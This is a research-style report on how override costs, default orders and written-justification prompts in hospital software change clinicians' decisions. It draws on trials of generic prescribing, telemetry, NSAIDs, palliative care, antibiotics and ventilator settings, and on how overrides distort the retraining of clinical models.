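A cost of departing from the recommendation may screen out mistaken departures if clinicians tend to be more confident when they are right. In the threshold model, the cost changes the decisions of doctors near the threshold but not those of doctors with strong evidence, at least if it is small or applies only after an error. The screening fails where confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. A doctor who is certain of an outdated rule will depart anyway, while a hesitant junior doctor with a correct suspicion may not.

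Errors are rarely equally harmful, so each side of the condition must be multiplied by the harm of the error involved. If missing a wrong recommendation is twice as harmful as wrongly departing from a right one, the cost that reduced errors to 80 still raises total harm from 130 to 150. The time clinicians spend on the remaining departures also counts against the cost if it takes away from other patients' care.

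### Compliance without a penalty

In the threshold model, a departure cost changes the threshold for treatment, whereas a mistaken belief in the advice changes p, the doctor's estimate of the chance of disease. A doctor who withholds treatment after "do not treat" but still puts that chance at 30% may be avoiding the trouble that departing from the advice would bring. If the doctor's estimate has fallen to 10%, the low estimate is enough to explain the decision.

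Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested belief in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless because both groups responded identically. Physicians had no form to fill in, no supervisor and no penalty for ignoring a label.

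In the experiment with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the rest. The correct rating for both was 50. In the experiment with the other 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the highly sensitive group and 37% of the rest, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2.

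The ratings distinguish belief from compliance, because physicians who were only going along with the labels could still have reported that the drug worked equally well in both groups. Physicians may have rated the drug lower for patients labelled less sensitive partly because they seldom treated these patients and so saw fewer of them recover after treatment. Those who treated more of these patients tended to rate the drug higher for them, but this correlation does not show which caused which.

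Removing a form or a threat of discipline would not correct such a belief. A departure cost could help sustain it, because doctors who rarely go against a recommendation rarely see what happens when they do. Vinas and colleagues did not test this.

Their physicians were online volunteers who reported their own profession, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. Because the disease was unfamiliar, some deference to the label was reasonable, and Vinas and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate this deference from bias. Reasonable deference is a less convincing explanation for why the physicians rated a useless drug at 67.6 after watching patients recover just as often without it.

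### What costly overrides do to the data

Hospitals and vendors may use overrides to judge whether software is working. In the example of 1,000 patients, clinicians override the software 110 times when doing so has no cost, so they agree with it in 89% of cases. Agreement rises to 96% with the cost that reduces errors and to 94.5% with the cost that increases them. The software is right 90% of the time in all three cases, so higher agreement doesn't mean that it has improved or that patients are better off.

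Retraining makes this worse if the developer treats each final decision as the correct answer. When departure has no cost, 40 wrong recommendations enter the training data as correct, compared with 70 under either departure cost. A hospital can therefore reduce errors today while hiding most of the software's mistakes from the developer.

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) argues that overrides are valuable training data if the developer knows why they happened. The clinician may know something missing from the record, disagree on the merits, lack time, be following a local protocol, or lack the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation. Treating these reasons alike can lead to what the paper calls suppression bias. If most clinicians override a sound recommendation to start a heart drug because they have never prescribed it, software retrained on those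 overrides may stop recommending it.

Singh and colleagues' remedy is to give more weight to clinicians with more skill in the relevant area. But their five categories describe overrides, so they leave out a clinician who disagreed but complied to avoid trouble. Their equation for acceptance includes the clinician's skill and the payment contract but has no separate term for the trouble of overriding. They estimate skill from how well the software's current model predicts a clinician's choices, so someone who always complies out of fear could look highly skilled. They recognize that some acceptances carry almost no information, and they propose checking the retrained model against patients' outcomes. The framework comes from a company, Altitude, which has not yet reported a validation.

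Singh and colleagues also describe a problem that retraining alone cannot fix. Once software stops making a recommendation, nobody can accept or override it, so there are no new data to show that dropping it was a mistake. Override rates may be low at exactly this point. They suggest monitoring recommendations the software has stopped making and occasionally testing them on held-out cases.

Outcomes are a better check than agreement, but treatment can change them too. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that wrongly predicts that a patient will die. If doctors believe the prediction and switch to palliative care, the patient may die, and the next version of the model will be trained on data that appear to confirm the prediction.

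A simulation of this feedback used intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Whenever the simulated clinicians accepted a false alarm, it was recorded as a positive. When they accepted every prediction, the false-positive rate kept rising with each update of the model. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, hardly moved, because it measures only how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. Scepticism among the clinicians greatly reduced the effect, and retraining on all past data was safer than using only the latest batch. Because the recording rule is an assumption, the simulation shows how the feedback works but not how fast a real system would deteriorate. If departing from the predictions were costly enough, even sceptical clinicians would accept all of them.

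The opposite distortion occurs when treatment prevents the predicted event. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) discusses a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. If closer follow-up keeps high-risk patients out of hospital, correct warnings look like false alarms.

A hospital can try to avoid this by checking predictions only among untreated patients. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues simulated this approach in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), with clinicians treating nearly everyone above a predicted risk of 50% and nearly nobody below it. If the model had gone wrong mainly for high-risk patients, the hospital took much longer to notice, because few of those patients were left untreated. If it had gone wrong equally at both ends of the scale, close adherence made little difference to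 detection time and may even have shortened it.

Feng and colleagues mention withholding the recommendation from a random group of patients, where that is ethical, to get cleaner data. A hospital could similarly waive the form or approval required to depart from the recommendation in a random sample of cases. Comparing overrides and outcomes in those cases with the rest would show how many departures the requirement had been preventing, and whether they were mostly good or bad.

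## Pre-selected orders in hospital software

Pre-selected orders are among the easiest recommendations to refuse, since the clinician only has to tick or untick a box. Hospitals can easily change these settings, and their software records every order before and after the change, so researchers have been able to study many of them. Almost all of these studies concern fixed settings, not machine learning.

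### Generic drugs at Penn Medicine

A generic drug has the same active ingredient as the brand-name version and usually costs less. Patel, Day and colleagues (2016), in *Generic Medication Prescription Rates After Health System-Wide Redesign of Default Options*, studied a change to the prescription screen at Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's hospital system. They looked at oral drugs for ten common conditions. Before the change, 75% of the prescriptions were for generics.

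In November 2014, the health system added a checkbox labelled "dispense as written" to the screen in every specialty. Prescriptions were for the generic equivalent, where one existed, unless the doctor ticked the box to choose the brand. Penn Medicine reported that the share of generics immediately rose to over 98%.

Penn had tried a different default a few years earlier, which *Using default options within the electronic health record* (2014) evaluated in two internal-medicine and two family-medicine clinics. Until then, a doctor who searched for a brand-name drug saw brand-name options followed by their generic equivalents. After the change, internal-medicine doctors saw only the generics and had to click on another tab to find the brand names. Patel and colleagues report that this raised generic prescribing by 5.4 percentage points. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions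 on physician behavioral change*, a literature review, gives increases of 10.5 points for beta blockers, which treat heart disease and high blood pressure, and 4 points for statins, which lower cholesterol. For proton-pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid, the increase was 2.1 points, but the true effect could have been zero.

Doctors could override either default with about one click, yet the checkbox had roughly four times the effect. Habit may explain the difference. The list in the earlier design did not show brand names, so a doctor who knew a drug by its brand name might open the other tab to find it. With the checkbox, the doctor could apparently choose the familiar name and still prescribe the generic. This comparison is rough because the two studies covered different clinics, years and drugs.

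Doctors ticked the box to override the generic default for 22% of prescriptions for Synthroid, a brand of the thyroid hormone levothyroxine, compared with about 2% for most drugs. Penn Medicine attributes this to a known difference in hormone levels between Synthroid and the generic. Many doctors therefore departed from the default when they thought they had a clinical reason to. The near-total switch to generics for other drugs suggests that few of the earlier brand-name prescriptions had reflected a firm preference.

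The checkbox appeared in all specialties at once, so the study had no comparison group, although it is hard to think of another cause for a sudden 23-point jump. In Healio's *Changing default options in EHR increases generic prescribing rates* (2016), Patel said the increase could lead patients to take their medicines more reliably and improve their health, but the study measured only prescriptions. US pharmacists can often substitute a generic when the doctor has written a brand name, so the drugs patients took probably changed less than the prescriptions did.

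### Unticking a box

A default can also cause the overuse that a hospital later wants to stop. The American Heart Association recommends telemetry, the continuous remote monitoring of a patient's heart rhythm, for a limited set of conditions. Overuse leads to unnecessary tests and so many alarms that staff stop responding to them. *Effect of default order set settings on telemetry ordering* describes a large academic medical center that, soon after installing its electronic record, gave its internal-medicine residents an admission order set with telemetry already selected. The center deselected it in autumn 2017 because residents were ordering telemetry for many patients who did not need it.

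*Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* reports that the share of patients with a telemetry order fell from 79.1% to 21.3% after an order set stopped pre-selecting telemetry. In the first 60 days the rate was already down to 23%. Two other order sets at the same center kept their settings, and their telemetry rates showed no significant change, so a general turn against telemetry cannot explain the fall. If the patients before and after were similar, nearly three-quarters of those who had been getting telemetry got it only because the box was already ticked.

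The researchers could not determine whether the change affected patients' care or safety. The lower rate is probably closer to what the guidelines recommend, but with a fall this large, some patients who needed monitoring could have missed it because their doctors forgot to order it.

Another hospital wanted doctors to order a platelet count after a platelet transfusion, to check whether the transfusion had worked, so it ticked the box for the test by default. Doctors had been ordering the count for 7% of patients. The rate rose to 59.4% while the box was ticked and fell to 7.5% after the hospital unticked it. An unrelated trend would be very unlikely to rise and fall on those dates. The return to the old rate also suggests that the default had not persuaded doctors that the test was worth ordering.

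### From the order to the patient

Doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, wanted to give hospital patients more non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), painkillers such as ibuprofen, hoping to reduce opioid use. They first tried a hard stop, which required clinicians to choose whether to order NSAIDs when admitting a patient. Clinicians ordered the drugs for 22% of patients both with and without the hard stop.

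*Electronic health record intervention to increase use of NSAIDs as analgesia* (Bongiovanni, Pletcher and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial of a pre-ticked order, with 1,049 clinicians and 9,595 hospital stays at three sites. About half of the clinicians saw an admission order set with an NSAID already ticked. The others saw the same drugs unticked and had to choose one or state that the patient had a contraindication, a medical reason to avoid them. By the end of the first full day, clinicians had ordered an NSAID in 43% of stays with the ticked box and 36% without it.

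The 7-point difference is much smaller than the changes at Penn or in telemetry. One reason may be that clinicians in the comparison group had to actively choose between two answers, whereas a doctor who forgets telemetry orders nothing.

The default had a smaller effect on the drugs patients received than on the drugs ordered. Nurses gave an NSAID in 34% of stays with the ticked box and 30% of stays without it. Opioid use did not clearly differ, either in hospital or in discharge prescriptions. Pain scores were slightly higher with the ticked box, though Bongiovanni and colleagues think the difference may not matter clinically.

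Clinicians ordered an NSAID despite a contraindication in 6.4% of stays with the ticked box and 4.9% without, even though both versions showed a warning listing the contraindications directly below the order. We estimate from the trial's counts that the ticked box added about 6.7 orders per 100 stays, of which about 1.5, or 23%, were for patients with a contraindication. In the comparison group, only 13% of NSAID orders were for such patients. These patients made up about 26% of everyone in the trial, so the extra orders went to them almost as often as if clinicians had not checked for contraindications.

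The differences are small, so the 23% is approximate. The trial also found no clear increase in deaths or kidney injury, or in gut bleeding once the analysis was limited to one stay per patient. But it confirms a weakness of pre-ticked drugs that we could not see in the numbers for generic prescribing. A generic is suitable for nearly everyone who would have taken the brand, whereas an NSAID can injure a patient with failing kidneys. The hospitals left neurosurgery out of the trial because of the danger of bleeding. Software that already holds patients' kidney results could leave the box empty for those with failing kidneys, and Bongiovanni and colleagues call for safety checks alongside pre-ticked orders.

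Default orders that require a specialist's time face a different limit. Palliative care specialists treat the symptoms of seriously ill patients and help them decide how much treatment they want. Katherine Courtright's team tested default orders for palliative care consultations at 11 US hospitals between 2016 and 2018. The patients were at least 65 and had advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. The hospitals switched from usual care to the default at different, randomly assigned times, and doctors could cancel any order.

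Clinicians cancelled fewer than 10% of the default orders for palliative care consultations, according to HealthDay's *'Default' Orders for Palliative Care Speed Relief for Hospital Patients in Pain*. Yet Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, reports that only 43.9% of patients in the default group had a consultation, compared with 16.6% under usual care. The trial did not require hospitals to hire more specialists, and a shortage of them probably explains much of the gap between orders and consultations. Patients in the default group who had a consultation got it about a day earlier on average than those under usual care.

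The default did not improve length of stay, the trial's main outcome. The typical stay was 4.9 days with the default and 5 days without it. Healthcare Innovation's *Study Describes Benefits of Ordering Palliative Care in EHR by Default* describes a second preplanned analysis, which estimated that a consultation shortened the median stay by 9.6% for patients who received one only because of the default. Nobody can identify these patients individually, so the estimate depends on statistical assumptions.

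The two results are compatible. The default led to a consultation for about 27 extra patients in every 100. If their stays were 9.6% shorter, stays across the whole group would be under 3% shorter, a difference too small for the trial to detect reliably. More patients in the default group were discharged to hospice care, and more left with an order not to attempt resuscitation. Deaths in hospital did not clearly differ. Whether the patients were better off depends mostly on whether they wanted this care, which length of stay does not measure.

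### Accepting an order and then dropping it

Even when a clinician accepts a pre-ticked order, the patient may never get the treatment. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure in 15 primary care clinics. The alert appeared when the doctor opened the patient's chart and contained pre-ticked orders for a blood-pressure drug and a blood test. The doctor had to accept the alert, put it off until the next visit or choose a reason for overriding it. Accepting only moved the orders into a shopping cart, where the doctor could sign them, save them for later or cancel them.

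Doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts and postponed another 14.6%. They moved the blood test into the cart after 28.2% of alerts and signed it in about a third of those cases, or about nine signed tests per 100 alerts. When the patient was new to the drug, doctors signed 33% of the orders they had moved into the cart for one class of drug and 38.8% for another. They signed only 12% to 14% when the alert recommended adjusting the dose of a drug the patient already took.

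An evaluation that counted acceptances would therefore have reported about three times as many orders as doctors signed, without showing why. A doctor using an admission order set has come to place orders, and one signature sends every ticked item. This alert appeared when the doctor had only just opened the chart. If the doctor accepted it and then did nothing, no treatment followed, so the recommended drug was never really the default. The most common reason for overriding the alert was that the doctor would measure the blood pressure again. One doctor asked for the removal of an alert "THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT". Samal and colleagues regard the timing as a major design flaw. They also note that doctors could postpone the alert without giving a reason, so some may have done so to avoid it. In 18 of the 182 cases, the doctor postponed it again at a later visit.

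Even so, in the randomized trial that produced these data, blood pressure fell more among patients whose doctors saw the alert than among those whose doctors did not. Doctors who saw it signed orders in line with the recommendation 49.9% of the time, compared with 34.6% under usual care. Many of them must have ordered the treatment elsewhere in the record, perhaps after talking to the patient. Counting only orders signed inside the alert would therefore have understated its effect, while counting acceptances would have overstated how often doctors used its ready-made orders.

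In four cases, a doctor seems to have signed a drug order by mistake. One patient noticed losartan, a blood-pressure drug, on a visit summary and wrote to tell the doctor they had never taken it. The doctor replied that it might have been a misunderstanding and removed the drug from the chart.

### When the default is wrong

Some defaults cause small harms to many patients. At the University of Rochester Medical Center, staff on a neurology ward identified routine checks and non-urgent medicines as common reasons patients lost sleep. The wording of drug orders was part of the cause. A doctor who wanted a drug given three times a day could order it "every 8 hours", which the software scheduled around the clock, or "three times daily", which it scheduled mostly in the daytime. Nurses were more than twice as likely to give overnight doses when the order said "every 8 hours", yet that was the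 pre-selected frequency for heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots.

Checks of pulse, temperature and blood pressure had a similar problem. Doctors could click a button marked "every shift", which put a check on the nurses' worklists every eight hours. The screen did not show doctors this schedule, so they could order a night-time check without knowing it.

In October 2021, the medical center changed the heparin default to "three times daily". The share of heparin orders with the new frequency rose by 72 percentage points at the main hospital and 89 points at an affiliated community hospital, but the share of heparin doses given overnight fell by only about 10 and 18 points. At the main hospital, "three times daily" meant 9 a.m., 5 p.m. and 11 p.m., and 11 p.m. counted as night in the study. The team had asked to move these times earlier, but others at the hospital refused because of nurses'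 shift changes in the emergency department. The dose times were therefore a second, less visible default, which the doctor placing the order did not control. Pharmacists and doctors were also sending colleagues reminders at the same time, so the new setting may not account for all of the improvement.

A wrong default can also lead to a medication error. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, an independent state agency, searched incident reports from 2004 to 2013. According to I Advance Senior Care's *EHR default values could lead to medication errors*, the agency's analysts started with 1,249 reports, found 487 that contained the word "default" and confirmed that 324 concerned default values in the software. Of these, 200 described a drug or other care given at the wrong time, and 71 described a wrong dose. When the analysts could trace the wrong information to a source, it was usually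 that somebody had failed to change the default. In 19 reports, the software had overwritten what the user had typed. Nine reports described a default that no longer matched current practice.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inappropriate use of EHR default values harms patients* reports that 97% of these errors caused no harm. Four caused harm, and two of those patients needed hospital care. HealthExec's *Penn. Patient Safety Authority explores “default value” EHR errors* describes cases including a dose of morphine given too soon after the previous one and a default dose of muscle relaxant that was higher than intended. The error reports cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because they include only mistakes that staff noticed and described with the word "default", and nobody counted the correct orders. They also cannot show whether defaults cause more errors than they prevent, since doctors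 who type every dose themselves also make mistakes.

*Long-term impact of a geriatric prescribing context*, by De Lima, DeVane and Drago, describes a hospital where the medication-related death of an older inpatient revealed that the software's default doses were unsuitable for older people. In July 2017, the hospital introduced separate default doses and frequencies for patients aged 75 and over. After a year, doses had fallen significantly for nine of the ten most commonly used drugs.

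La Rabida, a children's hospital, does not pre-tick any drugs in its order sets. The sets list commonly used medicines, but a clinician has to tick each one and usually edit the details, according to Relias Media's *Default values in electronic health records pose patient safety and liability risks*. This prevents a drug from being ordered because nobody unticked it, but it also removes the protection against forgetting that makes pre-ticked orders attractive. The better choice probably depends on the order, since an unnecessary weight measurement does little harm and an unnecessary muscle relaxant may do more.

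### How strong the evidence is

The reviews found that defaults change what clinicians order. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* found nine changes of default in hospitals, all of which moved orders in the intended direction. Last and colleagues' 2021 review of nudges for clinicians found the same for all six defaults it examined. The size of the effect varied widely, even within one hospital. The table gives more examples from the first review.

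| Change to the default | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Blood count ticked after a red-cell transfusion | 8.3% | 57.5% |
| Breathing test ticked for asthma admissions | 18.8% | 55.9% |
| Weight measurement ticked for asthma admissions | 79.2% | 94.8% |
| Antiseptic mouthwash added to admission orders | 55.3% | 90.4% |
| Opioid prescriptions of exactly 10 tablets, after 10 or 20 became the default | 20.6% | 43.3% |

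Both asthma measures came from the same order set, but doctors were already ordering a weight for most patients, so pre-selecting that order could add few more.

With the opioid default, more doctors prescribed exactly 10 tablets, but the average number of tablets per prescription did not change. The review still counts this as an improvement because one of the outcomes moved in the intended direction, although a shift towards the default number does not by itself show that doctors prescribed less. Defaults for opioids often do lower the amount, and *Experiences and Outcomes of Using e-Prescribing for Opioids* found reductions in six of eight studies.

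The study designs are mostly weak. The only study in the first review with a low risk of bias did not test a default. Of the 39 studies that Last and colleagues reviewed, 59% only compared the periods before and after a change. Many also included teaching or a reminder of the guidelines, which could account for part of the effect. One research team working in a single health system produced 31% of the studies, so other hospitals may not get the same results. Last and colleagues think publication bias is less of a concern than usual, since many of the nudges they reviewed had no significant effect. That is reassuring about nudges in general, but none of those nudges was a default alone, which could mean either that defaults always work or that hospitals rarely report the ones that don't.

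The weak designs matter less for effects as large as those on telemetry and platelet counts. Three of the default studies followed orders for a year or more and found that the effect lasted. There is much less evidence on whether patients benefit, and the two large randomized trials, of NSAIDs and palliative care, had disappointing results on their main clinical aims.

Machine learning could change which patients get a pre-selected order. Courtright's team used age and diagnosis, which staff can check easily. A model that predicts risk may find patients these criteria would miss, but when the model is wrong, the order appears for the wrong patient. The NSAID trial suggests that clinicians would not reliably remove it. The first review excluded studies of machine learning, so its favourable results do not apply to such systems.

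The University of Pennsylvania has been testing a more cautious use of predicted risk. *A Pragmatic Trial of an Active Choice Nudge* (2023) covers inpatients at six of the university's hospitals who are at high risk of dying within six months. An alert prompts the clinician to choose between providing palliative care personally, consulting a specialist and deferring the decision, so the software does not place an order by default. The planned enrolment was 16,000 patients, and the trial was scheduled to end in June 2026. Its main outcome is the number of days patients spend out of hospital over six months.

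## Having to write down a reason: antibiotics and ventilator settings

A doctor can untick a pre-selected order with a click and without explaining why. Some clinics, however, require a doctor who departs from the recommendation to write down a reason, which researchers call accountable justification. Trials have tested this requirement on antibiotics for colds and coughs and on ventilator settings in intensive care, with quite different results. The software in all of these trials followed fixed rules and used no machine learning.

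### How the antibiotic prompt works

Viruses cause the vast majority of colds, coughs and other acute respiratory infections in adults. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for these infections even though antibiotics do nothing against viruses. In *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013) suspected that more teaching would achieve little, because a doctor may know the guideline and still give in to a patient who seems to expect a prescription. So they designed a prompt that appears when a doctor is prescribing.

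1. The doctor orders an antibiotic and enters a diagnosis that does not call for one, such as a common cold, acute bronchitis or influenza.
2. An alert appears with a short summary of the guideline for that diagnosis.
3. A doctor who still wants to prescribe ticks a box and types a reason. There is no list of ready-made reasons to pick from.
4. The alert carries a notice that the reason will go into the patient's record, where other clinicians can see it.
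5. If the doctor types nothing, the software adds the sentence "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given" to the record.
6. If the doctor cancels the antibiotic, no reason is necessary and the sentence does not appear.

The prompt stays off for patients with certain other illnesses on record, because the guidelines may not fit them.

A doctor can therefore prescribe the antibiotic without getting permission or writing anything. Persell and colleagues still expected the prompt to work, because it signals that prescribing goes against professional standards and opens the decision to colleagues' judgment. It also makes not prescribing the default, since only doctors who prescribe have an extra step. The researchers added that people tend to regret a bad result more when it follows from acting than from not acting.

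Every reason takes about the same time to type, but some are more embarrassing to write down. A doctor who suspects pneumonia can comfortably say so, but one who is prescribing because the patient asked has to admit that, invent a better reason, or leave the software's default sentence in the record. Requiring a written reason could therefore deter bad departures from the recommendation more than good ones.

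### The trial in 47 practices

Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tested the prompt and two other methods with 248 clinicians in Boston and Los Angeles. "Suggested alternatives" showed clinicians a list of other treatments for the patient's symptoms. "Peer comparison" sent each clinician regular emails with their own rate of unnecessary antibiotic prescribing and the rate of the best tenth of their peers. Anyone outside the best tenth received the message "You are prescribing too many unnecessary antibiotics." The researchers randomly assigned each practice to none, one or a combination of the three methods for 18 months. They estimated each method's effect after adjusting for the others.

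The table shows the percentage of visits for these infections at which the clinician prescribed an antibiotic that the guidelines advise against.

| Method | At the start | After 18 months | Extra change compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (controls) | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | −5.2 points |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −5.0 points, not a clear effect |

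Prescribing fell by 18 percentage points in the group prompted to write a justification, but it also fell by 11 points among the controls, who had no prompt, so most of the drop would probably have happened anyway. Even so, the prompt prevented about seven unnecessary courses of antibiotics for every 100 visits (plausible range 2.9 to 9.1), which is a large effect for such a small demand.

Unlike doctors going about their ordinary work, the controls had volunteered, been paid and taken an online lesson on the guidelines, and they knew that researchers were looking at their prescriptions. A smaller trial shows how much this can matter. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016) tried the same three methods on 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic. Unnecessary prescribing fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2% within a year.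 It fell from 22.2% to 4.7% among clinicians with the written-reason prompt, and by more, from 29.4% to 5.9%, among those without it. After adjustment the prompt had no detectable effect, but the estimate was so imprecise that the prompt could have cut the odds of an unnecessary antibiotic by more than half or more than doubled them.

Ten doctors at the same clinic did not take part in the study, and their rate fell only from 35.3% to 28.6%. Persell and colleagues think that the participants mostly responded to being observed. If so, the prompt could add little, because it works partly by making doctors feel that somebody may look at the prescription, and the participants already felt that. The seven-point difference in the larger trial could then understate the prompt's effect on doctors who are not being observed. It could also overstate the effect, since doctors who volunteer for such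 a study may be readier than most to change.

Peer comparison emails worked about as well as requiring a written reason, although they added no work to prescribing. Concern about their standing can therefore change what doctors prescribe without any extra typing, and it may also account for much of the written reason's effect. The trial did not test this separately, because the justification prompt combined a guideline reminder, an interruption, a typing task and the knowledge that others could read the reason.

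Lowering the prescribing rate would not be worthwhile if it left patients with bacterial infections untreated. Meeker and colleagues counted the patients who left without an antibiotic and came back within 30 days with a possible bacterial infection. This happened after about 0.4% of visits in the control practices. The rate was clearly higher only in practices that combined written justification with peer comparison, at about 1.4%. A return visit does not necessarily mean the patient was harmed, and some of these patients may have had a virus first and a bacterial infection later. But the result is consistent with the worry that applying two kinds of pressure at once might deter some justified departures from the recommendations along with the unjustified ones.

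In the Chicago pilot, a doctor reviewed the return visits without knowing which method each clinician had received. In eight cases, or 0.31%, an antibiotic at the first visit might have helped. None of those patients died or had a long hospital stay, and the cases were spread evenly across the groups.

### When the prompt goes away

*Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, describes the year after Meeker's team ended its interventions. Unnecessary prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification group, while it continued to fall among the controls, from 14.2% to 11.8%. The starting figures differ slightly from those at the end of the trial, presumably because the follow-up used its own statistical model. The gap between the two groups shrank from 8.1 percentage points to 1.6,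 so the prompt lost about four-fifths of its advantage within a year. Roughly two-fifths of that shrinkage came from the controls' improvement and the rest from the rebound in the justification group.

The peer-comparison group's rate rose only from 4.8% to 6.3% and stayed significantly below the controls'. The researchers suggested that doctors quickly notice when a prompt stops appearing, whereas the emails may have made careful prescribing part of how doctors saw themselves. Debra Goff, an infection specialist at Ohio State University who did not take part in the study, told CIDRAP that doctors are competitive and public shaming works. But the emails went to each clinician individually, so any shame was mostly private.

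A conference report in The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, had described the benefits of the trial as durable. Both accounts can be right, because doctors who had never seen the prompt also improved. A year after it disappeared, doctors who had worked with it were still prescribing unnecessary antibiotics less than half as often as before the trial, but the other doctors had improved almost as much.

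The rebound also suggests that for some prescriptions, doctors had not changed their minds and had held back only because of the reminder or the trouble of explaining. If the prompt had convinced them that these antibiotics were useless, or had taught them the guideline, removing it should have made little difference. A hospital that wants the effect to last would probably have to keep the prompt running, and the researchers likewise recommended using such methods long term. The trial does not show whether doctors would still take the prompt seriously in its fifth year.

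### The same idea at the ventilator

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. The tidal volume is the amount of air in each breath, and too much can injure the lungs. In patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure, a randomized trial found that smaller breaths lowered the death rate by about ten percentage points. The usual target is 6 millilitres per kilogram of predicted body weight, which is calculated from height and sex. A man 170 cm tall has a predicted weight of about 66 kg, so his target is about 396 ml.

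Many patients get larger breaths than this. *Lung-protective ventilation strategy in acute respiratory distress syndrome*, a 2025 review, puts adherence to the target at 20% to 39%. *Increasing compliance with low tidal volume ventilation in the ICU* (Bourdeaux, Thomas and colleagues, 2016) starts from the premise that most clinicians claim to use small breaths but most patients never get them.

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried to close this gap in a trial called INPUT, which ran in 12 intensive care units from February 2021 to May 2023. The protocol, *Implementing nudges to promote utilization of low tidal volume ventilation (INPUT)* (Kerlin, Small and colleagues, 2021), describes three changes to the electronic record.

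The first was a default of 6 ml/kg, which the software calculated from the patient's height and sex and filled in when a clinician ordered ventilation. The clinician could opt out with one click. The second had no default, but a clinician who entered more than 6.5 ml/kg had to type a reason before the order could go through. The third applied to respiratory therapists, who run the ventilator and record its settings. A therapist who entered more than 6.5 ml/kg in the bedside record had to type a reason before recording anything else. For the man in the example, a reason was required above 429 ml, only about 33 ml more than the target.

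All the units began with usual care. On randomly assigned dates, they switched to either the default or the written reason for the order, and six months later each unit added the therapists' prompt. The outcome was the share of a patient's first 72 hours on the ventilator spent at or below 6.5 ml/kg.

Kerlin, Harhay and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging implementation of low tidal volume ventilation*, reported results for 4,412 patients. The median patient spent 45.7% of the period on small breaths. The adjusted estimates ranged from 47.1% to 57.8% across the study groups. No difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so neither the default nor the written reasons had a demonstrable effect.

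That is only limited evidence that the prompts failed. Even with the 8,000 episodes of ventilation assumed in the protocol, the trial would have had a nearly 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference, and the largest gap between any two groups was under 11 points. INPUT would probably have missed a seven-point increase in the use of small breaths, which is the size of the effect that written reasons had on antibiotics. The result does count against a very large effect, such as the 25-point improvement that the trial had the most power to detect. Results also varied from unit to unit, so an average near zero could include units where the prompts helped.

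### Why the results may differ

The two prompts have the same name but ask for different things.

| Prompt | Who has to answer | How often | If the box is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic order | The prescriber | At each such prescription | The order goes ahead, and the record states that no reason was given |
| Ventilator order | The clinician entering the order | At each such order | The order cannot go ahead |
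| Bedside record | The respiratory therapist | Once per patient for each therapist | The therapist cannot record anything further |

The ventilator prompts were stricter than the antibiotic prompt about leaving the reason blank. If the effort of typing mattered most, they should have had at least as much effect.

One difference is that the antibiotic trial counted prescriptions, each a single act by one person, while INPUT counted hours. A ventilator order only begins a treatment that continues for days while staff adjust the machine, so a clinician could order the recommended volume and the patient could still spend most of three days above it. The default orders for palliative care had a similar problem, with far more orders than consultations. It is uncertain how much of the contrast this difference in design explains.

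The therapists' prompt was meant to address what happened after the order, but it appeared only once per patient for each therapist. A therapist who had typed one reason could record high volumes for the rest of that patient's stay without typing another, so the prompt added very little work for a patient who needed dozens of entries.

Shared responsibility may also have weakened the prompts. With an antibiotic, the doctor who types the reason also made the decision. In intensive care, one clinician may enter an order that someone else decided on, and a therapist may record a setting that a doctor asked for. "As ordered by the doctor" is an easy reason to write, and it moves the responsibility back to the doctor. The PAIR Center, the Pennsylvania research group behind the trial, interviewed clinicians about the prompts and reports that units with closer collaboration between doctors and therapists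 may be better at applying recommended practices. That supports the idea but does not test it. Adding the therapists, who were the missing half of the team, produced no clear improvement, which counts somewhat against the idea.

The interviews also suggested that less experienced clinicians may rely on the software, while experienced ones already have their own habits. If so, a unit staffed by residents should respond more to the software than one staffed by senior specialists. The interviews alone can't confirm such patterns, but the protocol included a plan to check them against patients' data.

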